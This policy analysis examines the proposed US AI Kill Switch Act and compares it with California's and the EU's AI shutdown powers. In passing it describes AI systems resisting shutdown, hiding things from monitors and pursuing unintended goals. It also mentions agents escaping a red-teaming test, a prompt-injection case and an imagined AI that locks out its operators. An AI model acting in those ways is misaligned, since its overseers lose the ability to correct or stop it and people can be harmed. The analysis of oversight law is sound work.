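The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Lieu introduced on 23 July 2026 with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, has the most detailed procedure of the proposals. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict a model or shut it down. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

Such an order involves nine steps, from the triggering event to the model's return to service, and the bill covers eight of them.

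| Step | What the bill provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | Dangers that have not yet led to an incident |
| Evidence | The company reports an incident within 15 days of learning of it, and the Secretary can demand documents | How strong the evidence must be |
| Decision-maker | The Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | What happens if they disagree |
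| Choice of measure | Action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident | Whether milder measures must come first |
| Notice | The company tells users about the order and its effects, as far as practicable | Any warning before the service stops |
| Execution | The company carries out the order and preserves the weights and records | A deadline in hours |
| Verification | The company confirms, and CISA checks through an audit, records or an inspection | Copies on computers the company doesn't run |
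| Appeal | A petition within 48 hours, and a federal appeals court within 60 days | Any automatic pause in the meantime |
| Restoration | Nothing | When the order ends, and on what conditions |

### Which companies and incidents count

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, at current US cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

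Both thresholds can exclude a model for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is. Suppose a model took 40 million chip-hours to develop. At $3 an hour that is $120 million, so the bill covers it. If the price fell to $2, the same model would come to $80 million and would no longer be covered. A model released this June earned nothing last year, so the revenue test, read literally, would leave out new models during the months when people know least about them. A court might avoid this by counting revenue from all of a company's large models together. CISA could also correct both problems, since it would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year.

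Four kinds of event count as a covered incident. In the first three, a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". The fourth is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

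Only the fourth requires a minimum level of harm. If a hidden instruction on a web page makes an agent collect email addresses for a stranger, the agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal, and the developer might have to report it to CISA. Attacks like this are common enough that CISA could receive far more reports than it can read. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* says CISA would decide which incidents the law covers, but the bill's text lets CISA redefine only which companies and technology are covered.

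### The incidents that prompted the bill

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office wrote that the bill addresses the problems behind two events that summer, the attack on Hugging Face and the shutdown of Anthropic's models under an export law. The Secretary probably could not have issued an order in either case.

The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that an environment is no longer controlled once agents have escaped from it. But the bill doesn't define "other structured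 testing", so OpenAI would have had a reasonable defence.

In Anthropic's case, researchers had found a jailbreak, but nobody had reported any harm from it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, praised it for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The emergency power is narrower, because the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". But concealment and loss of control count as incidents even if nobody has been hurt, so the Secretary could sometimes act before a catastrophe.

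The timing may explain the poor fit. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, the day Hugging Face shut the agents out and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The sponsors could close the gap by counting any incident that affects systems outside the test, whether or not the model is on sale.

### Graded measures and the move to a backup

Under the bill, the Secretary may order the company to stop the model from producing answers, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the system down.

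Elsewhere, the bill lists slowing the model, disabling one capability and moving work to a backup among the options CISA must consider when it writes rules on what companies should be able to do. Lieu's office says the Secretary could also order a slowdown, which is probably correct because the bill allows any proportionate action and gives the four actions only as examples. But if CISA's rules leave an option out, a company could receive an order it has never prepared to carry out.

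The backup option is the most useful to customers and the hardest for a developer to carry out. An AI company can return its users to an earlier version of its own model, but it cannot move a hospital's appointment system to a competitor's model. A rule that places this duty only on the developer would achieve little unless customers had their own continuity plans. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised continuity as a concern for businesses within days of the bill's introduction.

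The bill also requires CISA to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but only when CISA writes rules. It does not separately require the Secretary to check which hospitals or power companies use a model before ordering its shutdown. The word "proportionate" may imply such a check, but an explicit requirement would be better.

### A week without an answer

If the Secretary orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and the model stays off in the meantime. If the company files at the Wednesday deadline and has no reply by noon the following Monday, the request counts as refused under the bill, so the company can lose a week of business without learning why its arguments failed.

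A company that receives an order can also challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Such courts can usually suspend an agency's order while they review it, so a company with a strong case might get its model back sooner. The bill gives this right only to the company that received the order, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, would have to find another legal route.

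A company that breaks the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. CISA would have to give it notice and a hearing first. The $20 million maximum would be about 15 times the daily AI revenue of a company that only just meets the revenue threshold (about $1.4 million), but about 15 per cent of the daily revenue of a company earning $50 billion a year. For the larger company, disobeying could cost less than shutting down. The Secretary could then ask the Attorney General to sue. A court order would be a much stronger threat, because executives who defy one can go to jail.

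### Testing the bill on a refund agent

The shop in the earlier example lost $240,000 ($6,000 a minute for 40 minutes), far below $100 million. Unless CISA treats wrongful refunds as a loss of control, the Secretary could not order anything, and the shop would have to rely on its own limits and its payment company.

Suppose a thousand shops of the same size use the same model, and a trick that works on one works on all of them. Together they lose $6 million a minute, so their losses pass $100 million in about 17 minutes. Each shop sees only its own losses, so at first nobody knows an incident has occurred. The AI company is in the best position to notice, because it receives the same complaint from a thousand customers.

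To address this, the Secretary could use the bill to order the AI company to block one pattern of use, such as complaints that contain the trick, while the model keeps answering other requests. But officials would very likely need at least several hours to learn of the problem, consult two other agencies and issue the order. If each shop contained its own losses within 40 minutes, the total would already be $240 million and the order would come too late. The order also would not apply to refunds that the model had already requested, because the payment company is not a covered entity.

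Requiring AI companies to prepare restrictions in advance would be more useful here than an emergency power to order them. A company that has built and tested a way to suspend one pattern of use could apply it within minutes, without waiting for an order. An order would mainly matter if the company refused to act.

### Testing it on a model with public weights

A developer that only publishes weights for others to download probably falls outside the bill, because it doesn't offer the model through a hosted service. If the weights are free, the developer may also earn far less than $500 million from them.

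A large cloud company that hosts the same model for paying customers could be covered if it earned enough from the model. The Secretary could then order the company to stop hosting it, and its customers would lose access. The order would not affect anyone running the weights on their own computers, and customers who lost access could do the same if a copy were still available to download.

The bill requires CISA to consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions. CISA could therefore extend them to more developers of open models, but it couldn't give those developers a way to stop copies they don't control. A rule requiring them to have one would in effect ban the release of open weights. If Congress wants such a ban, it should enact it openly.

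Lieu seems to have had mainly hosted models in mind. In an August interview described in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he called the matter urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies, which fairly describes the summer's incidents. Stopping a criminal who attacks with an open model would require controls held by cloud companies, websites and network operators, and the bill gives the Secretary no new power over them unless they also sell a covered AI system.

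### Where the American bills stand

At the end of November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may improve in the new Congress, because Democrats will control the House, and they elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post there on 18 November.

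Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring developers to have a shutdown capability. The poll is weaker evidence of whether voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, would leave that decision to the companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul blocked it. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy thought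 another study would only cause delay.

Paul's question shows why definitions matter. Lieu's thresholds would exclude a small company's prescription software, though perhaps not a very large company that builds a covered model into medical products. Kennedy's approach avoids the danger of a politically motivated order, but it doesn't help when a company misjudges the risk or doesn't want to lose revenue. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests in June but chose to let them run.

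Senate negotiators were also drafting a broader law that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Blocking a model before its release would avoid cutting off customers who depend on it, but officials would have to judge the danger from tests alone. Bernie Sanders also proposed banning superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that none had a timetable for a vote.

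### California's order, its recommendations and SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which did not become law. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to have the ability, before training began, to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of training and of any copies under their control. Developers would not have had to stop copies that other people had downloaded, so those copies could have kept running.

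Jackson (2025) reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly criticised SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest models even though smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He then commissioned an expert report, which was published in June 2025 and didn't mention a kill switch. SB 53, the safety law he signed later that year, relied mainly on transparency and incident reporting.

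Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, when he signed *Executive Order N-9-26*. The order gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI laws. The agency had to examine whether the state could require a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation repeatedly checking that it works. The order doesn't require any company to have a switch, and it gives no official the power to shut a model down.

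The recommendations came out on 18 November, and the governor's office announced them in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report recommends that companies develop verified plans for containing a dangerous model and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state doesn't have this power yet, although the announcement labels it "NEW: Emergency shutdown authority". The legislature would first have to pass a bill and the governor would have to sign it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the decision to sign will fall to his successor.

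Independent checking is the most valuable part of these proposals, since a developer may otherwise not know whether its switch works until it needs it. But it will take time to arrange, as California has until 1 May 2027 just to publish the criteria for organisations that want to do this work. The checks should also cover more than the AI company's own servers. A drill could show that a customer's agent goes on making payments after every instance has stopped, which an inspection of the switch could miss.

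### What the EU can order

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives different duties to the company that makes a system (the provider), the organisation that uses it (the deployer) and the authorities. Most of its rules on stopping a system apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans, and the shop's refund agent probably isn't in that category.

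| Article | Who acts | What they must or may do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider and human overseers | The design must let people halt the system in a safe state, with a "stop" button or a similar procedure | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployer | Suspend use of a system that may present a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |
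| 93 | European Commission | Request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |

The rules in Articles 14, 20 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the act that year to give companies more time. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. Until December 2027, a bank in Europe can use a loan-assessment system without the stop function that Article 14 will require.

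Article 14 requires more than a way to cut the power, because the designer also has to decide what should happen to a half-finished task. Article 26 is useful because the deployer is usually the one to see the harm and, once it recognises the danger, can suspend its own use without waiting for anyone else.

The amendments did not postpone Article 93, so the Commission has had this power over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Before using it, the Commission can evaluate the model and open a dialogue with the provider, which may offer binding commitments instead. If the provider ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, roughly what the American bill's maximum penalty would reach in a month.

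This procedure is better suited to a model that poses a lasting danger than to an agent that is already attacking a company. It gives the provider more opportunity to respond beforehand than the American bill does, but it has no fast track measured in hours. Like the American bill, it can't stop copies of public weights that people have already downloaded.

### Speed and review by a judge

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers have left unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Rozenshtein had made a related complaint about the June order, arguing that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it (summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026).

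Requiring a judge's approval first would force officials to state their evidence before anyone loses service, but it would take time. At the shop's rate of loss, a four-hour hearing would cost $1.44 million, and an agent that deletes databases could finish before the hearing began. Officials might also have to reveal a software flaw to explain why a model is dangerous, though courts can hear such evidence in private.

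American securities law offers a compromise. The SEC can suspend trading in a company's shares without a hearing, but only for ten business days. It once kept a company's shares off the market for more than a year by issuing consecutive suspensions, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that it couldn't keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. Similarly, the Secretary could order a shutdown at once, and the order would lapse after ten days unless a judge extended it.

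An expiry date would also provide the missing procedure for switching a model back on. To extend the order, the Secretary would have to explain what was still wrong with the model. The company would then know what to fix and could propose a limited restart, for example with one capability disabled. Without such a rule, the conditions for a restart are settled by private bargaining, as they were in June, and the company loses money every day it holds out.

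Ten days may be too short for an investigation that depends on thousands of long transcripts. But a judge who sees real evidence of danger can extend the order, so an order that lapses too early seems a smaller risk than one that never ends.

### Political misuse

A government that can switch off an AI company's main product could use that power to punish the company. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary must consult two other officials but doesn't need their agreement, and all three serve the president. The Act's broad definition of loss of control makes it easier to find an incident at almost any large developer. Information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. This would protect details attackers could use, but make it harder for outsiders to compare how the Secretary treats different companies.

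Narrow measures can be misused against individuals. The bill would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or merely of breaking the law or the service's terms. It doesn't clearly let the Secretary demand a suspension outside an emergency, but a company may find an informal request hard to refuse. An official could name a journalist's account and few people would notice, whereas the shutdown of a whole model makes the news within hours.

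The Secretary would have to report each order and the finding behind it to Congress, and CISA would have to verify that the company complied. These duties help, but the bill sets no deadline for the report, unlike Sobel's British clause. A requirement to publish a short version without technical details within a few days would let customers and competitors judge whether the reasons made sense.

### Critical services

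Some opponents think a mandatory switch would be more dangerous than the problem it is meant to solve. The title of a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), states the strongest form of this view. The piece begins with an imagined AI that attacks air traffic control and changes its servers' passwords to lock out its operators.

A kill switch could cause harm in at least two ways. An attacker who stole the right credentials, or convincingly impersonated a government official, could turn off a model that many essential services use. A genuine order could do the same if officials didn't know who depended on the model. But large AI companies can already switch off their hosted models, so attackers already have a target. A new law would mainly let more people start a shutdown. Requiring two people at the company to confirm an order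 by calling a known number would make a fake order less likely to succeed and add a few minutes.

The Secretary could also exempt some users. If a hospital's system is behaving normally and the danger comes from agents that browse the web, the Secretary could order the company to disable browsing and leave the hospital connected. This works only if the company knows which accounts belong to hospitals. If the fault is in the model itself, the hospital may need to stop using it more than any other user does.

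### Orders from several governments

By the count in Newsom's order, 32 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies are in California. The state could order one of them to shut down a model that runs on servers in Virginia and has most of its users in other states and countries. A federal official might conclude that the model should keep running, perhaps because a government department relies on it.

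Congress could settle such conflicts by overriding state laws. The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill from 23 July, went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary on 19 November of an approach that would instead keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed, so it is too early to say whether California's proposed shutdown power would survive.

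Lieu accepts that federal rules could replace state ones if they set a reasonable standard, but would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. That makes sense for safety tests, since a company can meet the stricter of two standards. Shutdown orders are different because a model can't be both on and off for the same user. If several governments can order shutdowns, they need to agree on who decides first, or the most cautious one will decide for all of them.

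The problem is worse when an order affects users in other countries. The Commission can restrict a model within the EU without affecting American users, but an American order to stop a model altogether would also cut off a clinic in Denmark. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, the clinic should receive notice if practicable, but it would have no right of appeal. The company would also have to preserve its records, which could include conversations that European privacy law requires it to delete.

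### When the customer fears the switch

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a customer may see a supplier's control over a model as a danger in itself. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of government systems.

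A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. But in August, in a case about a parallel designation under another law, a federal court in California had found that the government unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

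*If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, a post on the blog noahpinion, quotes a critic who objected to the Pentagon's original threat, arguing that the power was reserved for firms controlled by foreign adversaries, such as Huawei. The critic took the threat as a warning to every company to "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". The California ruling gives this view some support and makes the worry about political misuse of shutdown orders more than hypothetical.

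The security argument is still serious. A military unit that relies on a model during an operation could be endangered if the supplier withdrew it or changed its behaviour, whether because of a disagreement, a mistake or an intruder in the supplier's network. Hospitals and foreign governments have the same reason to worry. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would require large developers to keep this kind of control over their hosted models, so one part of the US government would be demanding an ability that another part had treated as a threat.

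A customer with its own secure computers can avoid the conflict by running the model there under a contract that forbids remote changes. The supplier then can't cut the model off in the middle of an operation, but it can't stop a malfunctioning copy either. The customer therefore needs its own way to stop the model, and staff who have the authority to use it and practise doing so. For a military system, the law could require a local off switch and have somebody outside the unit test it. The shop can't do this while it rents its model, so it should check its contract for who may switch the model off and how much warning it will get.
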